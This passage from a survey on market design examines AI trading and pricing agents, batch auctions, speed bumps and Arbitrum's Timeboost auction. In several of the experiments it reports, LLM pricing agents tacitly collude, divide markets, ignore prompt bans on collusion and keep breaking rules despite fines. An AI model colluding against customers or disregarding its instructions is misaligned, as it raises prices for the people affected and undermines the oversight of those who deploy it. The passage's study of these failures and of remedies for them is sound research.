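*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), a stricter test, found no usable profit. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before seeing the results and had AI models read news about S&P 500 companies before the market opened. The commercial models' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.075 with price moves from the previous close to the open, but almost none with moves after the open, when a reader of the news could trade. None of the planned strategies was profitable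 after costs and an adjustment for the number of strategies tried.

The researchers hid company names, but the commercial models still picked the right company from four candidates 62 to 74 percent of the time. Because those models came out after the test period, they may have remembered some of the outcomes. Remembering outcomes would have made the forecasts look better, so it cannot explain why the forecasts failed.

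The result is weaker evidence that profits had disappeared over time, because it covers only large companies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had already found that the largest companies' prices adjusted to bad news by the time the market opened. Slower markets may still offer opportunities. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) finds that language models' readings of news are useful where trading frictions delay price changes, but it pools data from 2010 to January 2026, so it does not show whether the advantage is shrinking.

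### Where the lost profit went

Suppose good news makes a share worth $103 while it still trades at $100. A fund that reads the news first buys at $100 and gains $3 at the seller's expense. Once rivals read the news just as quickly, they bid the price up to $102 before the fund can buy. The seller now gets $2 more, and the fund gains only $1, from which it must pay for its data and computers.

A fall in profit before costs suggests that prices have become more accurate and that the trader on the other side has benefited, while a fall that appears only after costs suggests that firms are wasting money trying to outdo one another. McLean and Pontiff measured returns before costs, as did Lopez-Lira and Tang, so their results fit the first explanation better. But the trader who benefits may be another trading firm, and funds may still spend the remaining profit on competing with one another.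 In Meng and Chen's model, investors respond to fading profits by buying more data and computing power, which makes their trading signals fade even sooner.

Other investors may also have to wait for the benefit. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds' use of generative AI made prices more accurate but at first widened the information gap between those funds and everyone else. That gap can widen bid-ask spreads, so an investor could get a more accurate price and still pay more to trade.

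### Do funds that adopt AI keep their lead?

Evidence from hedge funds suggests that an early lead can disappear. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) uses regulatory filings, job advertisements and descriptions of funds' strategies to identify funds that use AI to make investment decisions. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), AI-driven hedge funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other hedge funds before 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and early adopters lost their lead too.

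Skilled managers might be more likely to adopt AI. To account for this, Chen and colleagues compared AI-driven funds with other funds run by the same adviser. The AI funds earned about 0.35 percentage points a month more, which suggests that the strategies themselves mattered.

Why the lead faded is less clear. AI-driven funds managed only about $12 billion in 2024, so their trades are unlikely to have removed all the opportunities. Funds without an AI label may have adopted similar methods. The average correlation between AI-driven funds' returns was only 0.021, compared with 0.124 among other funds, which is evidence against Meng and Chen's assumption that AI investors crowd into the same trades.

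Generative AI may have given some hedge funds a new advantage. Sheng and colleagues inferred which funds used it by testing whether ChatGPT's readings of company conference calls helped explain the funds' trades. They estimate that 21 percent of hedge funds used it in 2022 and nearly 60 percent in 2024. Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on generative AI earned risk-adjusted returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds at the 25th percentile. A fund with good human analysts might make the same trades without ChatGPT, but the researchers' survey of fund managers supports their measure.

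The gains went mainly to large, older hedge funds and to those that had already hired AI specialists. Small and young hedge funds saw no significant gains, and neither did other kinds of investment company, so access to the same model was not enough to copy the advantage.

SMU's *Are AI and Big Data Creating Competitive Advantages* (2025) describes a study of mutual funds by Hu, Rohrer and Zhang that found a different pattern, with smaller funds benefiting more from AI. Following machine signals without human judgment could also lead to so much trading that the costs became prohibitive. In that case, trading costs take some of the profit from better predictions even without a race against rivals.

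These studies measure investment returns, which differ from a shop's profit margin. A fund's profitable trade usually moves the price against the next fund that tries it, whereas a shop that cuts its storage costs keeps the gain unless competition forces it to lower its prices.

### Life insurance and comparison websites

Customers can also gain when technology helps them search. In the mid-1990s, websites began showing Americans prices from dozens of life insurers within seconds. The sites covered term life insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period, but not whole life insurance, which includes savings and is harder to compare. Customers still bought their policies offline.

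Brown and Goolsbee (2000), in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?*, studied nearly 11,000 term life insurance policies sold from 1992 to 1997. Most of the price comparison websites started in 1996. The insurance records did not show who had used these sites, so they estimated Internet use by age, state, occupation and income from a survey of almost 100,000 people. They then compared prices for similar policies and buyers. The table shows price changes since 1992.

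| Type of insurance | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term life, all states | −7% | −19% | −27% |
| Term life, three states with the most Internet use | −6% | −19% | −32% |
| Term life, four states with the least | −8% | −9% | −13% |
| Whole life, all states | −7% | −1% | 0% |

Term life prices fell fastest where Internet use was highest, but only after the comparison sites appeared. Growing Internet use had no significant effect on term life prices before then, or on whole life prices at any time. Longer lifespans would not explain this pattern, because they should affect both kinds of insurance. The result also held when the researchers accounted for local death rates.

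Brown and Goolsbee estimate that growing Internet use lowered term life insurance prices by 8 to 15 percent between 1995 and 1997, saving buyers of new policies 115 to 215 million dollars a year. The version published in 2002 gives the same percentages. The data did not identify the insurers, so some of the apparent saving could come from customers moving to companies with worse service.

People who never used the websites may have benefited too. When the share of a group that had researched insurance online rose by one percentage point, the group's average price fell by about 2.5 percent. Savings by those extra researchers alone can't explain this drop, because their prices would have had to fall by 250 percent, more than the full price. Insurers may have lowered prices for everyone to attract the customers who compared. But the survey covered the whole population, and people who buy insurance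 may be more likely to research it, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

In the data, the spread in prices grew until about 5 percent of a group had researched insurance online, and then shrank. Suppose every insurer charges 300 dollars because nobody compares prices. When a few customers start comparing, one insurer may cut its price to 240 dollars to win them, while the others keep charging 300 to everyone else. Once many customers compare, charging 300 loses too much business, and prices move closer together again.

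### Entry, copying and comparison

In each of these markets, new competitors could enter or existing ones could challenge the leaders. When the New York Stock Exchange switched to automatic quotes, its own floor traders took part in fewer trades in the largest stocks, and others supplied more of the quotes. AI agents could make entry easier by letting a small shop rent pricing software instead of hiring a pricing team. They could also make entry riskier. A new kettle shop that undercuts established sellers may win many customers if those sellers take a week to respond, but few if their agents match its price within a minute.

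Rivals could also copy the advantage, although results for small hedge funds show that copying may require staff and data as well as software. An advantage in reading public news is hard to keep when language models are widely available, but private sales records can protect a firm's lead.

Copying helps customers most when it lowers costs or makes prices more accurate. Copying a rival's speed can lead firms to compete again to be the fastest. Copying a rival's pricing software can raise prices, as it did in the German petrol markets where every station adopted it.

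Buyers also need an easy way to find the better offer. Share traders can see the best quote, and the insurance sites let customers compare standard policies. AI shopping agents could make similar comparisons possible for products such as whole life insurance by reading the terms and estimating what each policy would cost over time. However, public prices also help sellers watch one another. An agent with first-proposal bias would also put little more pressure on prices than a customer who visits a single insurer.

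## Remedies for speed races

In the earlier example of ten trading firms and one share, out-of-date quotes were worth 800 dollars an hour to whoever reached them first. Investors paid that amount through the spread, and the firms spent it on speed. An exchange can reduce this amount by clearing orders in batches or delaying orders that take quotes. It can also sell the first place in the queue, which changes who receives the money but not how much there is.

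### Frequent batch auctions

A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval and clears them together at one price. Budish and colleagues proposed it in 2015 as a remedy for latency arbitrage, and *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) describes how it works. During the interval, traders send, change and cancel orders that nobody else can see. When it ends, the exchange adds up how many shares traders would buy and sell at each price. If supply and demand meet, everyone who trades gets the same price. Unfilled orders carry over to the next interval.

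Suppose the exchange clears orders every 100 milliseconds, and the fastest firms react 0.1 milliseconds sooner than a market maker who is offering 1,000 shares at 10.01. News then makes the share worth 10.05. If the news arrives in the middle of the interval, the market maker has time to cancel. A fast firm can buy at the old price only if the news arrives when it is too late for the market maker to react but not for the fast firm, a window that lasts one thousandth of the interval. Even then, arriving first does not help if several fast firms want the shares. They have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward 10.05 and returns most of the gain to the market maker.

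Buying speed does not pay for a lone fast firm if

$$\frac{d}{T}\,\lambda_J\,E[J] < c$$

where *d* is the firm's head start, *T* is the length of the interval, $\lambda_J$ is the number of jumps in value per hour, *E*[*J*] is what an average jump is worth on the whole quote, and *c* is the hourly cost of speed. In the example, 20 jumps an hour at 50 dollars each come to 1,000 dollars. With a 100-millisecond interval, the firm could expect to win 1 dollar an hour, far less than the 80 dollars that speed costs. With a 1-millisecond interval it could expect 100 dollars, and the race would resume. So the interval has to be long compared with the differences in speed between firms.

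When the condition holds, nobody in the model buys speed and competition pushes the spread to zero, so investors keep the whole 800 dollars. In real markets, the part of the spread that covers private information would remain.

Aldrich and López Vargas tested these predictions in 24 laboratory markets of six people each. The players chose whether to act as market makers, snipe or stay out, and whether to pay for a connection that cut their delay from 0.5 seconds to 0.1. Software then traded for them. Half of the markets traded continuously and half cleared every three seconds. The ranges in the table cover three set-ups that differed in the cost of speed, the number of investors and the frequency of news.

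| | Continuous trading | Batch auctions | Prediction for continuous | Prediction for batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players buying speed | 56–69% | 20–32% | 100% | 0% |
| Players sniping | 31–58% | 14–21% | 83% | 0% |
| Players making markets | 30–54% | 73–79% | 17% | 100% |
| Narrowest spread on offer | 0.23–0.71 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.32–0.57 | 0 |

In the laboratory market, batching cut purchases of speed by more than half, and spreads came close to 0.10, the narrowest the software allowed. A programming error that gave earlier orders priority within a batch may explain some of the remaining purchases. Because the market was designed to match the theory, the results show that people respond to the incentives roughly as predicted, but they are weaker evidence that real markets fit the theory.

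The players could also have earned more by tacitly agreeing to keep spreads wide. Aldrich and López Vargas calculate that each player in the batch markets would have made 20 to 35 units of profit per period this way, but players actually made between 0.4 and 1.5. Six people did not learn to collude in these auctions, though pricing agents with longer to learn might.

### Batch auctions in Taiwan and Europe

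The Taiwan Stock Exchange cleared orders every five seconds until March 23, 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the exchange's 100 largest stocks with similar Korean ones. Its main analysis leaves out February, March and April because the switch coincided with the start of the pandemic.

Market makers' losses rose when batching ended, as expected if batching protects them. Traders who posted quotes lost an average of 4.66 basis points to price moves in the 15 seconds after a trade before the switch, and 8.43 afterward. The part of the spread that they kept fell from 17.73 to 15.07 basis points. Investors pay the sum of these two amounts, so their cost rose from about 22.4 to 23.5 basis points.

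Relative to the Korean stocks, losses rose by 36.4 percent, the part that traders kept fell by 10.9 percent, and investors' total cost rose by 5.1 percent. These estimates come from separate calculations and are not quite consistent. In basis points, losses rose by about 1.7 and the part that traders kept fell by about 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. The increase in losses is therefore better established than the increase in investors' total cost. Among the less heavily traded stocks in the sample, the rise in losses and the fall in what traders kept canceled out, and continuous trading did not make prices clearly more or less accurate.

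Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion and associates moves to continuous trading with narrower spreads and more liquidity. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has an interest in the outcome.

European evidence is also mixed. When regulators there restricted dark trading, in which traders do not display their orders beforehand, more trading took place in auctions that run several times a second. Zhang and Ibikunle (2023) found in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* that increased use of these auctions reduced adverse selection, which is the loss that traders posting quotes suffer to those who know more or react sooner. It was also associated with worse liquidity and less informative prices. Unlike in Taiwan, where the whole exchange changed at once, the European auctions run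 alongside continuous markets. Indriawan and colleagues warn that traders may sort themselves between the two, which makes the effect of batching hard to isolate.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump is a deliberate delay on some or all orders sent to an exchange. If every message waits the same 350 microseconds, the market maker's cancellation and the snipers' orders come out in the order they went in, so the same firm wins the same prize. If the exchange delays only the orders that take quotes, the market maker can cancel in time even if it reacts later than the snipers by up to the length of the delay.

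It isn't always obvious which kind of delay an exchange uses. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, points out that IEX updates pegged orders, whose prices follow the market automatically, without any delay. Traders who use pegged orders therefore get protection that other traders do not, though many people describe the delay as equal for everyone.

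*Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (Khapko and Zoican, 2019) tested both kinds of delay on 56 students. Before each round, the students could spend up to their full budget of 10 or 20 coins on speed. Groups of three or four then competed for a stale quote worth 100 coins, while a computer playing the market maker tried to cancel it.

| Delay | Share of budget spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
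| Fixed, for everyone | 75% |
| Random, for everyone | 71% |
| Fixed, for snipers only | 60% |
| Random, for snipers only | 59% |

Delaying only the snipers cut the students' spending on speed by about a fifth. Delaying everyone had no statistically significant effect, although theory predicted that random delays for everyone would increase spending, because a trader may get a shorter delay than its rivals.

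The students kept spending because they were racing one another as well as the computer. The computer took five seconds on average to cancel its quote, but the time varied a lot, so the quote would still be available after a five-second delay about 37 percent of the time. That delay cut the expected prize from 100 coins to 37, and the fastest student still took it. A delay removes the whole prize only if the quote's owner reliably cancels before the delay ends. In the London races, the owner often did not try to cancel, though a delay might have given slower owners time to notice the news.

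### The delay at Eurex

On June 3, 2019, the German exchange Eurex began delaying orders that took quotes in French share options by three milliseconds. Cancellations and new quotes still went through at once. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) compared Eurex with Euronext, a rival that offers similar options and did not add a delay. Spreads narrowed on both exchanges for options on shares that both covered. The quantity available at the best prices also rose, by 17 percent on Eurex and 24 percent on Euronext.

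Fast traders seem to have moved to Euronext, the rival exchange. Le Moign had no direct record of who was trading, so she counted trades made within ten microseconds of each other. After the delay began, these trades rose from 26 to 35 percent of volume on Euronext and fell from 17 to 16 percent on Eurex. A delay on one exchange may therefore shift part of a race elsewhere without ending it.

The improvement at Euronext is puzzling because one theoretical model predicts that an exchange without a delay will get worse as snipers gather there. Le Moign suggests that the newcomers increased competition. Alternatively, something else may have improved both markets, in which case the delay had a smaller effect than it seemed to. For options that only Eurex offered, she found less fast trading but no other effect.

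Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that delays improve trading on the exchange that introduces them, but that their effect on the whole market is uncertain. Some of these exchanges are very small, and others changed several rules at once. Toronto's TSX Alpha, for example, introduced new fees along with its delay. The review also covers a stricter rule at the European exchange Aquis, which in 2016 banned trading firms from taking quotes for their own profit. Spreads there fell 11 percent and adverse selection fell 16 percent, with no sign of harm to other exchanges.

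### Selling a head start

Arbitrum is a blockchain network that processes transactions more cheaply than the main Ethereum network and then records them there. A system called the sequencer orders the transactions, normally by arrival time. When the price of a digital currency moves on a large exchange, trading programs race to trade on Arbitrum at the old price.

In this race, messages take unpredictable routes to the sequencer, so a slightly faster connection is worth little. Traders send many copies of the same transaction, hoping that one will arrive early. The other copies fail, and each failure costs a fee and stays publicly visible on the blockchain. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) models this as a Tullock contest in which traders spend money on copies. By the earlier formula, five traders competing for 10 dollars would spend 8 dollars in total.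 If each failure cost one cent, they would send 800 copies, and 799 of them would fail.

On April 17, 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a head start for each minute of trading. Traders submit sealed bids before the minute begins, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The winner's transactions go straight to the sequencer through an "express lane", while everyone else's wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

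In Capponi and Zhu's model, the auction winner puts more effort into racing because the head start makes that effort more productive, but the losers cut back so much that total effort falls. The prize stays the same size, and whoever offered the old price still loses money on the trade. Traders pay more of the prize to the platform and spend less of it on racing. Arbitrum already collected the fees on failed copies, which means much of society's saving is the network capacity those copies would have used.

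### Early results from Timeboost

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four similar networks for two months before and after the launch. They counted a transaction as a duplicate if the same sender had sent an identical one within two seconds. Duplicates on Arbitrum fell sharply relative to the other networks. In a separate analysis of Arbitrum alone, duplicates fell by 36 to 44 percent, depending on the adjustments for market conditions. Combined revenue from failed duplicates and auction payments rose by 81 to 136 percent.

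The estimates for Arbitrum alone are only weakly significant after the fullest adjustments. Only one network adopted the auction, so some other change on Arbitrum that spring could also have contributed. The blockchain does not record what traders spent on computers and staff. Still, the fall in duplicates is direct evidence that changing timing rules can reduce one form of racing.

### Who bought the head start

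*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025) covers a longer period of Timeboost, with data that now run to April 2026. Three firms won 99.74 percent of almost 500,000 auctions. Selini Capital and Wintermute mainly used the express lane to trade on price differences between Arbitrum and outside exchanges. The third firm, Kairos, resold access to the lane one transaction at a time.

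The auctions raised about $7.1 million for Arbitrum, but revenue fell after February 2026. Around that time, Kairos introduced a dedicated service for the kind of trading that Selini and Wintermute did. The two firms had been bidding against each other, but increasingly bought access from Kairos instead. Kairos won 91 percent of the auctions from mid-February onward, and the average price of a minute fell to $5.65, from a range of roughly $10 to $30.

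The pricing rule explains the fall, because the winner of a second-price auction pays only the runner-up's bid. If the 20-dollar bidder in the example drops out, the winner pays 5 dollars instead of 20, even though the lane is still worth 30. Messias and Ferreira Torres write that the design allows collusion. Their data show that competition weakened, but firms could have switched to a cheaper supplier without any agreement.

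Failed transactions also remained common. About 30 percent of express-lane transactions failed, compared with 14 percent of all Arbitrum transactions before the launch. After the launch, the overall failure rate fell only slightly, to just under 13 percent. Failures in the lane increased after Kairos took over, partly because it sent transactions from several customers without checking whether they conflicted. In one block, Kairos submitted six transactions, and only the first two succeeded. All six succeeded when the researchers replayed each one alone at the top of the block.

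These findings are compatible with the earlier fall in duplicate transactions. Capponi and Zhu's data end in June 2025, long before Kairos became dominant, and measure duplicates rather than the failure rate in the express lane. The auction appears to have reduced racing at first, before resale brought some of it back inside the lane.

Shorter auction rounds might help. On average, the winner used the lane in only 11 percent of the blocks during its minute, so it paid for a lot of time it did not need. Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest that shorter rounds would be cheaper and could attract more bidders. They also suggest letting several firms share the lane. In Capponi and Zhu's model, when there are many traders, giving the head start to more than one can reduce total racing further.

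### Why exchanges may keep the race going

An exchange may lose money by adopting a better design. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) traces this to how American exchanges earn their income. Any share can trade on any exchange, and regulations prevent an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange is showing. Exchanges therefore compete so hard for trades that the average fee is only about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side.

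Exchanges face much less competition when they sell speed. Only Nasdaq can rent out space beside its own computers, and a fast connection to the New York Stock Exchange doesn't help a firm win a race on Nasdaq. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from fast data and connections in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees.

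Suppose three exchange groups each earn 250 million dollars a year from selling speed. If one switched to batch auctions, its narrower spreads would attract investors. It could charge them part of what they saved and earn, say, 400 million. But its rivals could copy the design. Competition would push trading fees back down, and nobody would need to buy speed, so all three would earn less than before the switch. Each group may therefore decide not to switch if it expects the others to copy it.

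As in tacit collusion on prices, each exchange gives up an immediate gain because of how it expects its rivals to respond. The argument is theoretical, and exchanges have other reasons for caution. Fast traders bring in a lot of business, and Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that exchanges fear losing it. Trading volume rose when Taiwan's exchange abandoned batches, which supports this concern.

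A regulator could require every exchange to change its design. Budish, Lee and Shim argue that a smaller intervention might be enough, such as a period in which rivals may not copy the first exchange to switch, or help with the cost of entry. Capponi and Zhu point out that auctioning priority avoids part of the problem because the platform keeps the proceeds. But a platform that earns money from the prize in a speed race also has a reason to preserve that prize.

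### Timing rules for AI agents

These tests all concern trading. Applying their results to AI agents that shop and sell is an inference, and it is strongest where sellers race to answer first.

To counter first-proposal bias, a platform could hold all offers for ten seconds and then show them to the buying agent together in random order. In the earlier example of three restaurants, the fastest would lose its 400-dollar advantage. The holding period would have to be long compared with the differences in response time between agents. For language models these differences can be seconds, so the intervals that work for trading would be far too short.

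In the closest test, Paliskara and colleagues tried a checkout block on group orders. The block worked, which shows that a platform can stop an agent from acting too early, but the experiment did not involve competing sellers.

The platform would also need to control when the agent sees each offer. If a restaurant can contact the agent directly or through another marketplace, its offer can still arrive first.

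The offers are harder to compare than orders on a stock exchange, where every share is the same and the exchange can rank orders by price. Meals and repairs differ, so the agent has to judge them, and it may choose whichever offer is listed first, as the *Toolflation* buyers often did. In that case, listing the offers in random order would remove the reward for being fast, but also the reward for charging less. For standard products, the platform could sort the offers by total price instead.

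A lottery rewards sellers for entering many times. If one of three restaurants submitted eight offers under different names and the others submitted one each, it would win 80 percent of the orders. Arbitrum's traders sent duplicates for much the same reason. A platform could allow one offer per seller, but it would have to verify identities. Messias and Ferreira Torres point out the same problem with limiting how many auctions one firm can win, since a firm could bid under several identities.

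Batching also leaves sellers free to compete through computing power and persuasion. They could spend the ten seconds running larger models to predict what a customer will pay or which wording will win the sale. Some of this effort might produce better offers, but some would only move sales from one seller to another. In *Toolflation*, sellers gained nothing from speed but still competed through exaggerated descriptions.

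Delaying every seller equally would do little, because the fastest would still answer first. Selling the first position could be worse for customers. If the buying agent accepts the first offer whatever its quality, the three restaurants would each bid up to 400 dollars for the position, and the platform would collect the money, but the meals would be no better. The platform would then profit from the agent's bias and have little reason to correct it. The platform in Affonso's simulation similarly learned to rank sellers by payment. An auction is more promising when the winner's earnings depend on how well it serves the customer, as in the auctions for answering prompts that Trivedi and colleagues simulated.

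## Remedies for prices that stay high

Holding offers for ten seconds removes the reward for answering first, but it would do little to lower the price when four kettle shops all charge 2.05. That price holds because a shop that cuts it gains about 0.15 in one round, then loses 0.12 in every later round once the others retaliate. Some remedies change these gains and losses, while others change the data the pricing software receives or the instructions its owner gives it.

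### Giving prominence to sellers that cut prices

An online marketplace decides which offers customers see, so it can make a price cut more profitable for a seller. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two ways of doing this.

Under the simpler rule, the platform shows each customer only the cheapest few products in a category. If sellers compete, they cut prices to cost so that their products are shown, and customers gain even when the platform hides as many as 63 percent of the products. But customers lose if patient sellers collude. For example, if the platform shows only one of two colluding kettle shops at a time, the price that maximizes their joint profit under the demand formula falls from 1.93 to 1.80. Consumer surplus also falls, from 0.33 to 0.29, because customers no longer have a choice of kettles.

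The second rule also rewards past price cuts. The platform again shows one shop, but that shop now keeps its place in the next round unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and two shops share the place at 1.80, each earning an average of 0.276 a round. One of them could charge slightly less than 1.80, win the place and earn 0.55 in that round, then drop to 1.30. To displace it, the rival would have to charge less than 1.00, which is below cost, so the first shop keeps every customer and earns 0.283 a round, slightly more than it earned by colluding. Retaliation no longer works, so it doesn't matter how patient the shops are. Both shops compete for the place, which in theory drives the price down to cost.

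Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers. The figures for the simple rule apply when every customer sees only one shop. The figures for the second rule apply when 96 or 99 percent of customers see only one shop, the shares at which it worked best.

| | Price, distinct products | Consumer surplus, distinct products | Price, similar products | Consumer surplus, similar products |
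|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | −7% | −7% | −8% | +35% |
| Rule that rewards past cuts | −18% | +25% | −15% | +75% |

With distinct products, the second rule brought the average price from 1.68 to about 1.38, below the 1.47 that the shops would charge if they competed without the rule. It worked less well when all customers saw only one shop. The hidden shop then earned nothing across a wide range of prices, so its program had little to learn from. When Johnson and colleagues let the programs see which shop held the protected place, the gain in consumer surplus rose from 25 to 50 percent. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) add that rules like this stop the programs from taking turns in the top place and splitting the profit.

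Amazon gives some reason to doubt the simple rule, since it usually features one of the cheapest offers and resetting software still raised prices there. The second rule has a different weakness, because a new seller has to beat the incumbent by the full margin. Johnson and colleagues suggest in a supplement that the platform could occasionally ignore the incumbent's advantage and feature the cheapest seller. In theory, prices still fall to cost if this happens rarely enough.

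The platform may not want lower prices, because many marketplaces take a share of sellers' revenue. In the simulations with distinct products, the platform would break even under the second rule only if each 1 percent gain in consumer surplus brought in 2 percent more customers. With similar products, an increase of 0.3 percent would be enough. A platform may prefer to rank sellers by payment, as in Affonso's simulation, so a regulator might have to require a rule like the second one.

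### Limiting when prices can rise

Since April 2026, Germany has allowed petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, according to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*. Austria has had a noon rule since 2011.

Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the German government's first evaluation of the rule found steadier prices over the day, but probably not lower ones. Drivers now know the best time to fill up, but the hoped-for fall in prices has not come, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026). Many stations also broke the rule, and Funk (2026), in *Gegen 12-Uhr Regel verstoßen*, reported the first penalties in July. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) describes how criticism had grown enough by September for the state of Schleswig-Holstein to bring the rule before the Bundesrat, Germany's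 upper house. Fuel prices also move with the price of oil, so comparing prices before and after April cannot isolate the rule's effect.

A limit that applies only to price increases may do little to lower prices. A station that cuts its price at one in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day, but its rivals can match the cut within minutes, as they could before the rule. The rule also makes all increases happen at noon, so no station has to go first and wait for the others to follow. Both effects could help stations keep prices high, although drivers who know that prices rise at noon can buy just before then.

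Slowing price changes differs from batching orders because it leaves every seller's price public and lets each seller choose its own. It can change how long a seller that undercuts keeps its extra customers before the others respond.

Delaying rivals' responses to a price cut would stop tacit collusion only if the delay were impractically long, about six years in the four-seller market. The patience threshold in that market is 0.56, and at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar that arrives in six years is worth 56 cents today.

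Requiring firms to set prices on the same schedule could do more where the problem is that one firm can change its prices faster than another. In Brown and MacKay's model, a shop that can respond during the week leads its slower rival to charge 1.64 instead of 1.47. If both shops had to set their prices on Sunday and keep them for the week, each would charge 1.47 again.

Changing prices less often could also prolong high prices. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds to settle, usually at competitive prices. At one price change a day, that would take more than 1,600 years. Fewer price changes also make each cut easier for rivals to notice.

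### Restricting rivals' private data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends rents, and any nonpublic data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least a year old. The company also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

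The restriction could weaken collusion by making discounts harder to detect. A landlord may advertise an apartment at 2,000 dollars a month but quietly rent it for 1,800. Without recent lease data, competing landlords may not notice, so they would not retaliate.

In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one of two agents could not see its rival's prices. They write that this result supports the theory behind the RealPage case. However, the hidden prices were ordinary selling prices, which the settlement leaves visible wherever landlords advertise them. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that information helps sellers coordinate, but is weaker evidence about the effect of removing only confidential data.

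Limits on nonpublic data would not have affected most of the language-model experiments. In the studies by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, prices stayed high even though the agents saw only their rivals' posted prices and their own results. Hiding posted prices from sellers would be difficult, because customers need them to compare offers and a seller's agent could collect them by posing as a customer.

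San Francisco went further and banned automated rent-setting. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* objects that the ban also blocks software that makes the market more competitive. The rent study partly supports this objection, since buildings that used pricing software cut their rents faster in the recession.

### Instructions and penalties

The easiest remedy to apply to a language-model agent is an instruction in its prompt not to collude. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared this with outside penalties in a market like Lin and colleagues', where two firms decide how much to produce of two goods. They ran 90 markets with no rules, 90 in which every prompt included a ban on collusion and market division, and 90 with a monitoring program that could penalize firms.

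The monitoring program checked public data on output and market shares for patterns such as each firm concentrating on one good. It first issued a warning, then fines that started at 35 percent of the firm's profit for the round and rose to 100 percent for repeated violations. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. Firms could regain good standing by returning to more competitive behavior.

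Severe market division occurred in 50 percent of markets with no rules, 44 percent with the written ban and 6 percent with penalties. The table gives the average severity on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Models running the two firms | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Grok-4 Fast | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
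| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

A ban leaves the profit from collusion as it was, while a penalty can remove it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for a penalty that is large enough:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected loss from that penalty. In the four-seller market, each firm gains 0.12 per round from colluding. If the regulator catches a colluding firm in one round out of ten, the penalty has to be at least 1.20, or six rounds of monopoly profit.

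The agents did not always obey, even with penalties in place. The program issued 427 fines across the 90 markets and took some action in 81 of them. The agents also received a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to recover, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the fines from that of more specific instructions.

It is also unclear how much customers gained. The severity scale uses the same two measures as the monitoring program, concentration and specialization, so firms could improve their scores without lowering prices much. Total profits were only 16 percent lower than with no rules, and the fines may account for part of the drop.

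*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* measures prices directly. It uses DeepSeek-V3.1 to run both shops in the two-seller market, with seven runs for each remedy. The results below are for the profit wording from Fish and colleagues' experiment.

| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
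| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market, while the damages worked without any message. In each round, a program reduced a shop's profit by its accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance of detection, and the agent saw only the lower profit. The agents' notes contain no clear evidence that they recognized the penalty. The design follows the economist Joseph Harrington's model, in which a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on. A cartel that has decided to risk a fixed fine has no reason to overcharge by less, but damages grow with the overcharge.

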